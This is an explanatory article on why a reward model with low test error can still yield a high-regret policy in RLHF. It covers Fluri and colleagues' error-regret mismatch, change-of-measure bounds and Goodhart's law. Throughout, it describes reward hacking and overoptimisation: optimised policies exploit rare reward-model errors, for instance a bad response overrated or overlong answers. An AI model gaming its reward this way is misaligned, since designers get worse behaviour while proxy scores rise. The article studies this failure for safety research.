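# Why a reward model with low test error can still produce a policy with high regret

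## What are reward-model error and policy regret?

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, to earn as much reward as possible. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but nobody has a formula for much of what people want from a language model, such as a helpful answer or a good short story. Reward learning therefore estimates the reward from data. Engineers first fit a reward model, written R̂, to examples of human judgement. They then train a policy to score as highly as possible on R̂. They would prefer to use the true reward R, which scores behaviour as the designer or the human judges would, but R plays no part in this second step.

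The error of the reward model is the distance between R̂ and R on data like that used to fit it. The regret of the policy is how far its results, judged by R, fall short of the best that any policy could achieve. A reward model can be accurate on its training distribution even though a policy that is optimal for it has high regret. Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) called this failure error-regret mismatch in a LessWrong post summarising their paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They attribute it to a change of distribution, since the optimised policy may do things that were very rare in the data.

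Training now uses both learned reward models and automatic checks. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, uses programs to verify answers in mathematics and code. It uses a learned reward model only in the last of its eight stages, to improve the quality of open-ended answers that no program can check.

### The procedure for a language model

The best-known form of reward learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a language model that engineers have fine-tuned on good example responses. This model, before any reward optimisation, is the reference policy. Given a prompt s, it produces a response a with probability π_ref(a | s).

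To produce preference data, annotators see two responses to one prompt and pick the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal response from scratch. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from the public dataset PRISM. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer, and that comparison is a complete data point, with no grade for either answer.

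To get from comparisons to scores, RLHF needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(a₁ preferred to a₂ | s) = exp R(s, a₁) / [exp R(s, a₁) + exp R(s, a₂)] = σ(R(s, a₁) − R(s, a₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal reward, the annotator picks each with probability 50%. If one response's reward is higher by 1, the annotator picks it with probability 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is 88%.

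The reward model itself is usually a language model with a new last layer. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, describes the common design: engineers take the network's internal representation at the end of the text and add a small linear layer that turns it into a single number, R̂(s, a). Training then minimises, over all the comparisons,

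−log σ(R̂(s, chosen response) − R̂(s, rejected response))

The loss on a pair is 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores the chosen response 2 points lower.

This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes no prediction, and a score of zero has no special meaning. When Chang and colleagues ran an open reward model over three public preference datasets, the preferred responses averaged 17.06 in one and −4.23 in another. The rejected responses in the latter dataset averaged −8.41. The gap between those two averages is informative, but the negative sign does not mean that the preferred responses were bad.

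In the last step engineers train the policy π, starting from the reference policy, to maximise

E[R̂(s, a)] − λ · E[KL(π(· | s) ‖ π_ref(· | s))]

where the first expectation runs over prompts and over the responses that π gives to them, and λ > 0 sets the weight of the second term. That term is a penalty for leaving the reference policy. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the old ones:

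KL(π(· | s) ‖ π_ref(· | s)) = Σₐ π(a | s) · log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree. If π always gives one response that the reference policy gave once in a thousand times, the divergence is log 1000, or about 6.9. Liu and colleagues give a closed form for the maximiser on each prompt, in which π(a | s) is proportional to π_ref(a | s) · exp(R̂(s, a)/λ). A large λ keeps the policy close to the reference policy, while a small λ puts nearly all the probability on whatever scores highest on R̂. In practice, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation approaches this maximum in many small steps.

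### Return and regret

The general setting for such problems is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution μ over starting states, a transition rule for the probability of each next state, a reward R(s, a) and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. A policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action in each state. Its return is the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

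J(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γ·R(s₁, a₁) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂) + …]

At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third of an immediate one.

It helps to rewrite the return as an average over what the policy does. Count how often π takes action a in state s, discount later visits by the same factor γ per step, and multiply by 1 − γ so that the counts add up to one. The outcome is a probability distribution over states and actions, Dπ, and the return is simply

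J(π) = E over Dπ of R(s, a), divided by (1 − γ)

Two policies with the same Dπ have the same return, whatever else distinguishes them.

For a language model, the process usually has only one step, which makes it a contextual bandit. The prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. As Lambert explains in another chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the response does not determine the next prompt, one reward covers the entire response, and there is nothing to discount. The return is then the average reward of the policy's responses, and Dπ(s, a) is μ(s) · π(a | s), the probability of drawing prompt s and then drawing response a from the policy.

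A return means little alone, since it depends on the units of R. Fluri and colleagues therefore normalise the shortfall:

Reg(π) = [max J − J(π)] / [max J − min J]

The maximum and minimum are over all policies, and regret is defined only when they differ. The best policy has regret 0 and the worst has regret 1. If returns range from 2 to 10, a policy with return 8 has regret (10 − 8)/(10 − 2) = 0.25. Multiplying R by a positive constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change a policy's regret.

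A regret near 1 is disastrous on any scale, but whether a small regret is acceptable depends on the denominator, which grows as the worst policy gets worse. For a chatbot, the worst policy gives the most harmful possible response to every prompt, so a regret of 0.1 could still be a poor result.

### Three errors

Let D be the training distribution, meaning the distribution of states and actions that the reward model's training and test data come from. In textbook RLHF, annotators compare responses sampled from the reference policy, so D is μ(s) · π_ref(a | s). In practice, D can differ from this. For example, Chang and colleagues used an existing reward model and collected no new preferences, so its training data did not come from labelled responses of the policy they were about to train.

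The training error is the average error of R̂ on the very examples that engineers used to fit it. The test error is its expected error on fresh examples from D. With the measure that Fluri and colleagues use, the test error is

E over D of |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| / range R

where range R is the highest value of R minus the lowest. A test error of 0.02 thus means that R̂ misses by 2% of the full scale on average. (In informal passages they write of low training error, but their formal definition uses the expected error under D.) The third error is the same average over Dπ instead of D, which is to say the error on the policy's own outputs.

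Supervised learning has a good theory of how training error relates to test error. If a model is fixed in advance and its error on any example lies between 0 and 1, its average error on n independent examples from D is an average of n independent draws, each with the test error as its mean. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this average differs from the test error by more than δ is at most 2·exp(−2nδ²). For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.02, that is less than one in a thousand. In training, however, the engineers choose the model after seeing the data, and may pick one that was lucky on it. If they choose among M candidates, the bound grows by a factor of M, which more data can offset. For a large neural network, counting candidates gives a useless bound, so theorists need finer measures of complexity. A held-out test set avoids this problem because the engineers choose the model without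 seeing it.

The guarantee assumes that the examples are independent and come from one fixed distribution, D. Preference data may not meet the first condition. For InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, annotators ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and nine responses produce 36 pairs that share a prompt. Lambert reports that shuffling such pairs into the dataset as if they were unrelated makes the reward model overfit. Engineers can fix this by handling all the pairs from one prompt together. Violating the second condition is more serious because the guarantee applies only to D. A larger sample from D gives a better estimate of the error under D but does not by itself bound the error under Dπ.

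But whether the policy's score is accurate depends on the error under Dπ. Let Ĵ(π) be the return of π when the rewards come from R̂. Since a return is an average over Dπ, the gap between Ĵ(π) and J(π) is at most the average of |R̂ − R| over Dπ, divided by 1 − γ. For a bandit, the division is unnecessary. Even a tiny error under Dπ does not guarantee low regret, because R̂ may also underrate a better policy, which training then passes over.

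Engineers can compute the mean absolute error only in experiments where they know R. In practice, they measure how well R̂ predicts held-out preferences. A reward model can do well on this measure and still have a large absolute error. For example, R + 100 predicts every preference as well as R does and has the same optimal policy, but its mean absolute error is 100. Fluri and colleagues show that for many common training objectives, the mean absolute error gives an upper bound on the loss. A reward model with a small absolute error therefore also does well on those objectives, so any example that combines low absolute error with high regret also combines low loss with high regret.

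### The question, and what counts as a safe distribution

Fluri and colleagues ask whether the regret must be below L, the most regret the designer will accept, when the test error is at most ε and the policy is optimal for the learned reward R̂.

Put this way, the question assumes that a true reward exists and that R̂ is close to it on D, which leaves out whether human judgements express what people want. They may well not. The basic Bradley–Terry model treats all annotators as one, while Liu and colleagues review evidence that annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and that ignoring these differences can bias the estimated reward. The question also assumes that training finds an optimal policy, which leaves out the quality of the optimiser. These assumptions make a negative answer stronger, because a mismatch that appears under them would appear even with faultless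 judges and flawless optimisation.

The formal definition allows for a penalty on the policy, such as the KL divergence. Let ω(π) ≥ 0 be a continuous penalty and λ ≥ 0 its weight, with λ = 0 for no penalty. A training distribution D is safe, for a given R, ε, L, λ and ω, if every reward model R̂ and every policy π̂ that satisfy

1. E over D of |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| / range R ≤ ε, and
2. π̂ maximises Ĵ(π) − λ·ω(π)

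also satisfy Reg(π̂) < L. Every other distribution is unsafe. For RLHF Fluri and colleagues use an adapted version, in which the first condition concerns predicted preferences and the penalty is the KL divergence from the reference policy.

The word "every" makes this a worst-case definition. D is unsafe if even one reward model meets the first condition and leads to a bad policy, however unlikely a real training run is to produce that model. Fluri and colleagues treat the fitting of the reward model and the training of the policy as black boxes, which they say is the only assumption they could work with. They acknowledge that deep learning often does better than worst-case theory would suggest, and they leave open how many of the failures seen in practice come from the cases they analyse. So "safe" is a strong guarantee, while "unsafe" means only that low test error does not by itself rule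 out high regret.

The simplest example of this definition has one prompt and two responses, a good one with R = 1 and a bad one with R = 0. D gives each response probability 1/2, and there is no penalty. A policy that is optimal for R̂ can choose the bad response only if R̂ scores it at least as high as the good one. Because the true rewards differ by 1, R̂'s errors on the two responses must then add up to at least 1. Each response carries half the weight, so the test error is at least 0.5. For any ε below 0.5, every reward model that passes the test therefore leads to the good response and regret 0, so D is safe.

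## How does policy optimisation turn a small error into a large regret?

In the example with two equally likely responses, the threshold of 0.5 was high because bad responses made up half of the training distribution D. When bad responses are rare in D, a much smaller test error is enough to produce a policy with high regret.

### An example with three responses

Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses:

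| Response | Probability in D | True reward R | Learned reward R̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary | 0.899 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bad | 0.001 | 0 | 1.01 |

The reward model scores the good response and the ordinary response correctly but is badly wrong on the bad response, which occurs once in a thousand draws. Its test error is therefore 0.001 × 1.01 = 0.00101, or about 0.1% of the range of R.

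R̂ also ranks pairs well. If two responses are drawn independently from D, one is good and the other ordinary with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.899 = 0.1798, and R̂ ranks them correctly. Exactly one is bad with probability 2 × 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.001998, and R̂ ranks them wrongly. The accuracy on pairs of different responses is therefore 0.1798/0.181798, or 98.9%. Including pairs of identical responses and counting them as correct would raise this to 99.8%.

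The flaw would be even harder to detect with human labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators prefer the good response to the ordinary one only 62% of the time, because the rewards differ by 0.5. On such labels, the true reward R would predict 62.3% of the comparisons correctly and R̂ would predict 62.0%. A test set of 10,000 comparisons measures accuracy to within about half a percentage point, so it could easily miss this 0.3-point difference.

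With no penalty, the optimal policy for R̂ gives the bad response every time, because R̂ scores that response 1.01 and no other response above 1. Its true return is 0, the lowest possible, so its regret is 1. A policy that sampled from D would have a true return of 0.1 × 1 + 0.899 × 0.5 = 0.5495 and a regret of about 0.45. Optimisation therefore raises the proxy reward from 0.55 to 1.01 while lowering the true return to 0. Any score above 1 for the bad response would have the same effect, so a test error just over 0.001 is enough to produce a regret of 1. That is about one five-hundredth of the error needed in the example with two responses.

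### Where the regret comes from

Let π* be the best policy under R, and let π̂ be optimal for R̂. As before, J is the return under R and Ĵ the return under R̂. Adding and subtracting the proxy returns of both policies gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because no policy has a higher proxy return than π̂. Leaving it out can only make the right-hand side larger. In a one-step problem each return is an average reward, so

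J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E over π* of (R − R̂) + E over π̂ of (R̂ − R)

The policy's shortfall is at most the amount by which R̂ underrates the best policy plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen policy. (In a problem with many steps, the averages run over Dπ* and Dπ̂ and the sum is divided by 1 − γ.) In the three-response example, R̂ doesn't underrate the best policy, and it overrates the chosen policy by 1.01. Adding the omitted bracket, 1 − 1.01 = −0.01, gives the true shortfall of 1.

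Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, derived a split of this kind for offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has only a fixed dataset. They argue that overrating of the chosen policy is the harder part to control. The best policy doesn't depend on which data the learner has, but the chosen policy depends on the same data as the errors in R̂. If someone picked a policy without looking at R̂, its overestimates and underestimates would cancel on average, provided the errors were unbiased. But training picks π̂ because R̂ scores it highly, and a high score can come from a high true reward or from a large overestimate.

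They illustrate this with a bandit in which the learner estimates each action's reward by averaging noisy trials. If the noise has variance 1, the average of N trials has variance 1/N. Suppose that 100 actions all have a true reward of 0 and that the learner has tried each of them once. Every estimate is unbiased, but the highest will be about 2.5 on average, and the greedy policy takes that action. With 100 trials per action, the figure falls to 0.25. Uneven data are worse, because a worthless action tried once can have a higher estimate than a good action tried hundreds of times. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (2022) uses the same split for learners that choose from a restricted set of policies, and it also identifies overrating the chosen policy as the most difficult part.

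Assuming the worst case removes the dependence on π̂. Neither the underrating nor the overrating can exceed the largest error on any response, so the shortfall is at most twice that error. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), which compares training losses for reward models, similarly bounds the regret of a greedy policy using the largest estimation error. In the three-response example, the largest error is 1.01, a thousand times the average. A held-out sample from D gives a good estimate of the average error but may give almost no information about the largest. Liu and colleagues make the related point that what matters in RLHF is how much true utility is lost at the response that maximises R̂, and that good accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't determine this loss.

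Regret depends on the direction of an error as well as its size. If R̂ had scored the bad response −1.01 instead of 1.01, the test error would have been the same, but the optimal policy would have given the good response and had regret 0. If R̂ had instead been right about the bad and ordinary responses and scored the good one 0.49, the test error would have been 0.1 × 0.51 = 0.051, about fifty times larger than in the original example. The optimal policy would then have given the ordinary response, with a regret of 0.5, which is still lower than in the original example.

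### How much a change of distribution can magnify an error

Reweighting connects the error under D, which the test measures, to the error under the policy's own distribution Dπ. Write e for the absolute error |R̂ − R|. If D gives some probability to everything the policy does, then

E over Dπ of e = E over D of (Dπ/D) · e

where Dπ/D is the ratio of the two probabilities. The policy multiplies the weight of each error by this ratio. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the average of a product by the product of the two root mean squares:

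E over Dπ of e ≤ √(E over D of (Dπ/D)²) · √(E over D of e²)

Averaging the squared ratio over D is the same as averaging the plain ratio over Dπ. This average is one more than the χ² divergence, which *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) defines as

χ²(P ‖ Q) = E over P of (P/Q) − 1

Putting the pieces together gives the change-of-measure bound:

E over Dπ of |R̂ − R| ≤ √[(1 + χ²(Dπ ‖ D)) · (E over D of (R̂ − R)²)]

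The bound uses mean squared error, but the test error here is mean absolute error. A cruder bound applies to mean absolute error, which under Dπ is at most the largest probability ratio times its value under D.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) applies the χ² bound to language models and describes the square root of 1 + χ² as an amplification factor for the reward model's error. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) also uses a reward model's accuracy under the reference policy to bound its error under other policies, and the bound loosens as the χ² divergence grows.

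In the three-response example, the optimised policy gives the bad response with probability 1 and D gives it with probability 0.001. The ratio is 1000, so 1 + χ² is also 1000. The mean squared error under D is 0.001 × 1.01² = 0.0010201. Multiplying this by 1 + χ² gives 1.0201, whose square root, 1.01, is exactly the average error under the optimised policy. The regret is 1, only 1% lower. Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality when its two factors are proportional, and here the error and the probability ratio are both zero except on the bad response. So nobody can improve the bound in general. A better guarantee requires assumptions about how the reward model errs or which responses the policy gives.

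The same calculation gives a smaller bound for a policy that always gives the good response. D gives that response with probability 0.1, so 1 + χ² is 10, and the average error under this policy is at most √0.010201, or about 0.1. This is a tenth of the bound for the other policy, although the reward model and its test error are the same. The difference comes from coverage, which is how much probability D gives to what a policy does. Pessimistic methods, which choose a policy by a deliberately low estimate of its reward, make use of this difference.

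A high χ² divergence can also come from a real improvement. If the rare response had been very good and R̂ had scored it correctly, the optimised policy would have had the same divergence of 999 with no error. Much of the reason for doing reinforcement learning is to find good behaviour that the reference policy seldom produces. The divergence limits how much larger the error can be under the optimised policy than on the test distribution, and the actual increase depends on whether R̂ is wrong about the responses that the policy makes more likely.

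### Selection on noise

An optimised policy's score can disappoint even when the reward model is no less accurate on its outputs than on anything else. This effect and the one in the three-response example are easy to run together, since both are cases of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate them. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy also selects for the noise in it. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. (They describe two further forms, one due to interventions that break a causal link and one due to other agents with goals of their own.)

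The simplest model of regressional Goodhart is a proxy equal to the true reward plus independent noise. Write X for the true reward of a randomly drawn response, Z for the noise and X̂ = X + Z for the proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected true reward of a response with proxy score x̂ when X and Z are both Gaussian:

E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

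The formula is the ordinary linear regression of X on X̂. The slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of X̂. Since the noise Z is independent of X, the covariance is Var(X), and the variance of X̂ is Var(X) + Var(Z).

Suppose X has mean 0 and variance 1, and Z has mean 0 and variance 0.25. The slope is then 1/1.25 = 0.8. A response with a proxy score of 3 has an expected true reward of 2.4, and one with a proxy score of 5 has an expected true reward of 4. The proxy overestimates the second response by more (1 rather than 0.6), but the second response is still the better choice. A higher score remains better however noisy the proxy is. If the noise has nine times the variance of the true reward, the slope is 0.1, so each extra point of proxy reward still adds 0.1 to the expected true reward. Gao and colleagues also prove an approximate version of this result for noise that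 is bounded and small, and they conclude that if this were the only effect, true reward would have to keep rising with the proxy.

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, so a larger n means stronger optimisation. The table compares the noise example with the three-response example, giving the expected proxy and true reward of the kept response in each. The noise columns use the variances 1 and 0.25 from above.

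| n | Noise: proxy | Noise: true | Three responses: proxy | Three responses: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.551 | 0.550 |
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.828 | 0.818 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 1.001 | 0.905 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 1.006 | 0.368 |
| 10,000 | 4.31 | 3.44 | 1.010 | 0.000 |

With Gaussian noise, the true reward rises all the way down the column. In the three-response example it rises at first, since a few extra draws are likely to include a good response and unlikely to include a bad one. It peaks at 0.954 when n is 38. After that, nearly every batch contains a good response, so drawing more mainly raises the chance of including a bad one. Between n = 38 and n = 1,000, the expected proxy reward increases by only 0.015, while the true reward falls by more than half. This is overoptimisation, and it can't be detected from the proxy column alone.

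The policy moves away from D in both cases, but the error differs where it ends up. The Gaussian noise has the same spread among the highest-scoring responses as everywhere else, so a held-out sample from D is enough to estimate how much disappointment to expect. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.5, the slope would be 0.9975 and the disappointment would be negligible. Under this model, a low test error does protect the policy, so error-regret mismatch must come from something else.

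The conclusion depends on the noise having thin tails, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart (2024)* proves a theorem for noise that is still independent of the true reward but has much heavier tails, so that when the sum of two errors is enormous, it is almost always because one of them is enormous. If the true reward has sufficiently lighter tails than this, then as t grows, the expected true reward of responses with a proxy score above t approaches the average over all responses. Nearly all of the most extreme proxy scores are then due to a single very large error, and the responses that receive them are on average no better than responses drawn at random. If optimisation raised the true reward at first, it would eventually lose the whole gain.

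El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise find that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines the outcome. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. So a fall in true reward doesn't prove that the reward model fails in some special region, although the theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* only shows true reward falling back to the average. In the three-response example, the optimised policy falls below the average of 0.55 and ends at 0.

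### Failure outside the familiar range

Extremal Goodhart does not require freak errors. One of the two causes Manheim and Garrabrant describe is a model that is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. The line may be an excellent approximation over the range of the data, but selection then moves outside that range, to where the curvature matters.

For example, suppose the true reward for an answer is 2x − x², where x is its length in thousands of words, up to a limit of 2. The best answer has 1,000 words and a reward of 1, while an answer of 2,000 words has a reward of 0. Suppose also that the training data contain only answers of up to 100 words, with lengths uniformly distributed, and that the fitted reward model is R̂ = 2x. Its error is x², which never exceeds 0.01 on the data and averages about 0.003. Since the true reward also increases with length in this range, R̂ ranks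 every pair in the test set correctly. But the optimal policy for R̂ writes 2,000 words, which gives a proxy reward of 4, a true reward of 0 and a regret of 1. Answers of that length have zero probability under D, so the χ² divergence is infinite and the change-of-measure bound places no limit on the regret.

The other way is a change of regime, where R̂ captures the correct relationship in the observed region but a different one applies beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is wind speed, whose relationship to height changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Even accurate measurements near the ground don't show what happens higher up. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and notes that the latter is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

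Sparse data lead to extrapolation even without a sharp boundary. In the three-response example, a training set of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing no bad response. R̂'s score for the bad response then depends entirely on how the network generalises from the other two. It might generalise well, and there is no mathematical reason to expect an overestimate. But a language model has an enormous number of possible responses, most of them absent from any dataset, and overrating just one kind can be enough to give the policy high regret.

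Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n on the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a large "gold" reward model in place of the true reward. With n = 10, the selected answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it was a garbled sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The gold score didn't keep falling as n grew. With n = 30,000, the selected answer was about potholes, and its gold score was higher than the sponge answer's. Either noise or a systematic flaw in the proxy could have led to the selection of the tornado answer, and a single overrated answer isn't enough to tell which.

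Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments rose and later fell as optimisation continued, which the formula for Gaussian noise doesn't allow. They infer that either the noise violates the formula's assumptions or another form of Goodhart's law is involved, and they expect extremal Goodhart to be the main cause. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. They report having seen optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. This makes extremal Goodhart a plausible explanation, but a fall in the average doesn't by itself rule out heavy-tailed noise.

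## Can the test error be made low enough to guarantee low regret?

In the three-response example, a test error just above 0.001 was enough to produce a regret of 1. If the test error is below 0.001, the regret must be 0. To make the bad response optimal, R̂ has to overrate it by at least 1, which adds at least 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 to the test error. Making the ordinary response optimal requires a larger test error, at least 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

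Fluri and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.1 that such a threshold exists for training without a penalty, provided D gives positive probability to every pair of state and action. For every L above 0, some ε above 0 makes D safe, so a low enough test error guarantees that regret stays within any positive limit the designer sets.

The reason is that absolute errors can't cancel. The test error is the sum, over all pairs, of D(s, a) times the error at that pair, and no term is negative. Each term is therefore at most ε, so the error at a single pair is at most ε/D(s, a), as a fraction of the range of R. In the three-response example, a test error of 0.0001 limits the error on the bad response to 0.0001/0.001 = 0.1. As ε shrinks towards zero, so does the largest possible error at every pair, including the rarest. Eventually R̂ is so close to R that any policy optimal for R̂ is also optimal for R.

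This argument requires D to give every pair a positive probability, because the test error places no limit on the error at a pair with probability zero. In the earlier example about length, the 2,000-word answers had probability zero. A language model normally meets the condition because the last step of its computation gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a positive probability. The condition fails if engineers collect training data with a sampling method that discards unlikely tokens.

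### How low the error must be

Proposition 3.2 of Fluri and colleagues gives an explicit value. D is safe if

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range J / range R) · min D · L

Here range J is the return of the best policy minus that of the worst, and min D is the smallest probability that D gives to any pair.

The allowed error is proportional to L, so halving the acceptable regret also halves the allowed test error. It is also proportional to min D, because dividing the test error by the probability of the rarest pair gives the largest error the reward model could have on that pair. The ratio of the two ranges is needed because test error is measured as a fraction of the range of R, and regret as a fraction of the range of J. If all policies have nearly the same return, even a small absolute shortfall in return is a large regret.

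The factor 1 − γ allows for errors that add up over time. Suppose an agent chooses once between two rooms and then stays in the chosen room forever. The right choice gives an immediate reward of 1, the wrong one gives 0, and neither room gives any reward afterwards. With γ = 0.99, the later steps have a total weight of 99. If R̂ overrates the wrong room by 0.0102 at each of these steps, the room's proxy return rises by about 1.01, so an error of about 1% of the reward range is enough to reverse the choice. The earlier limit on the gap between Ĵ(π) and J(π) divides by 1 − γ for the same reason. The simulation lemma, a standard result on how much a policy's return can differ between two decision processes, does too. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) restates and refines it.

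A bound of the same form as Proposition 3.2 has a short derivation. Write m for min D.

1. Every pair has probability at least m, so m times the sum of all the errors is at most their average under D. The sum of |R̂ − R| over all pairs is therefore at most ε · range R / m.
2. The discounted number of visits that a policy makes to a pair is Dπ(s, a)/(1 − γ), which lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). For any two policies, these numbers differ by at most 1/(1 − γ).
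3. The earlier split of the shortfall showed that J(π*) − J(π̂) is at most the sum, over all pairs, of the difference in visits times R − R̂. Multiplying the limits from the first two steps bounds this sum by ε · range R / [(1 − γ) · m].

Dividing by range J turns the shortfall into regret:

Reg(π̂) ≤ ε · range R / [(1 − γ) · m · range J]

This is below L whenever ε < (1 − γ) · (range J / range R) · m · L. The condition is the same as in Proposition 3.2 but without the √2, so it allows an error about 1.4 times larger.

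The three-response example has only one step, so γ can be set to 0. Both ranges are 1, and m is 0.001. For L = 0.1, the elementary bound requires ε to be below 0.0001 and Proposition 3.2 requires it to be below about 0.00007, while the exact threshold is 0.001. The elementary bound is ten times stricter than this example needs because it also has to cover less favourable rewards. Suppose the common response had a true reward of 0 and the rare one a true reward of 0.9. R̂ would then make the rare response optimal by overrating it by only 0.1. The regret would be 0.1 and the test error would be 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, which is the elementary bound's limit. Fluri and colleagues state that their own bound is tight up to a factor of √2, and the elementary derivation recovers that factor. A better general guarantee therefore needs more information than these formulas use.

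One kind of extra information is how well D covers the policies that matter. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proved an earlier bound of this kind in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. They measure the distance between two reward functions in a way that ignores changes that never affect which policies are optimal, such as multiplying all rewards by a positive constant. Their bound on the shortfall is proportional to this distance, to 1/(1 − γ) and to a coverage constant K. K must be large enough that, at every time step, no transition is more than K times as probable under either reward function's optimal policy as it is in the data. As the distance goes to zero, the returns of the two optimal policies converge.

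K never needs to be larger than one over the smallest probability in the data, and it can be much smaller if the data resemble what the two policies do. But a designer who doesn't know these policies can't rely on K being smaller, and Gleave and colleagues note that computing the policies is often intractable. For uniform data, they give a general upper limit on K of the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 40,000 for 100 states and 4 actions.

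### The threshold for a language model

The number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100, or about 8 × 10^469, possible responses of 100 tokens. Their probabilities add up to at most 1, so the least likely response has probability at most about 10^−470. The table gives the largest test error that the elementary bound allows for a single prompt and L = 0.1.

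| Response length in tokens | Smallest probability is at most | ε must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10^−5 | 2 × 10^−6 |
| 2 | 4 × 10^−10 | 4 × 10^−11 |
| 5 | 3 × 10^−24 | 3 × 10^−25 |
| 10 | 1 × 10^−47 | 1 × 10^−48 |
| 100 | 1 × 10^−470 | 1 × 10^−471 |

Ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds the last of these values to zero. The table also shows the best case, because the smallest probability is this large only if D is uniform, and annotators would then be comparing random strings of tokens. A real language model concentrates its probability on a tiny fraction of responses, and the rarest ones are far less likely than this.

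The bound could be stricter than necessary for language models, because it depends on the rarest response, whereas what matters is the rarest response that is bad enough to cause high regret. If all the very rare responses were good, D could be safe at a much larger ε. But most strings of 100 random tokens are gibberish. Suppose only half of all possible responses are bad enough to give a regret of at least L. The rarest of these has a probability of at most about 2.5 × 10^−470, and R̂ can score it as highly as the best response while adding no more than this probability to the test error. With many prompts, R̂ can overrate one such response for each, and the average added error stays below the same limit. So the exact threshold is also about 10^−470 or lower.

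Low test error therefore does bound regret in the limit, as the error approaches zero. For a language model, however, no test error that anyone could reach or verify guarantees low regret for every reward model with that error. Theorem 3.1 still has some practical value in small problems. With three responses, none rarer than one in a thousand, engineers could realistically meet its condition.

### Reaching the threshold by training

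Fluri and colleagues point out that engineers could in principle keep training until the test error fell below ε, but that this might take infeasibly long. Statistical learning theory gives an idea of how long. *Pointwise or Pairwise* proves guarantees for choosing a reward function from a finite set of candidates. If the set contains the true reward, or a function that differs from it by the same amount for every response to a given prompt, the guaranteed mean squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the amount of data. More labels for the same prompts help only up to a point, since part of the bound depends on the number of prompts. The mean absolute error is at most the square root of the mean squared error, so reducing its guaranteed value tenfold takes a hundred times as much data. Ignoring constants, guaranteeing an error below ε would take about 10^11 labels for one-token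 responses and 10^942 for 100-token responses.

More data may not lower the error enough. If no candidate model matches the true reward, the guarantee for models fitted directly to numerical rewards includes the best candidate's error, which doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. A neural network's error could be lower than the guaranteed bound, but not plausibly by the hundreds of orders of magnitude needed.

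A strong assumption about the form of the reward would change the calculation. The safety definition covers every possible R̂, including one that equals R everywhere except on a single string. Suppose instead that R and R̂ are both known to be a constant times the length of the answer, and that the data are answers of up to 100 words, with lengths spread uniformly. If the two constants differ by c per thousand words, the average error on the data is 0.05c. If the longest possible answer is 2,000 words, the largest error is 2c, which is only forty times the average, even though D gives most lengths no probability. But it is hard to know that the assumption is true. In the earlier example about length, R̂ had this form but R did not.

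### Verifying the threshold with a test set

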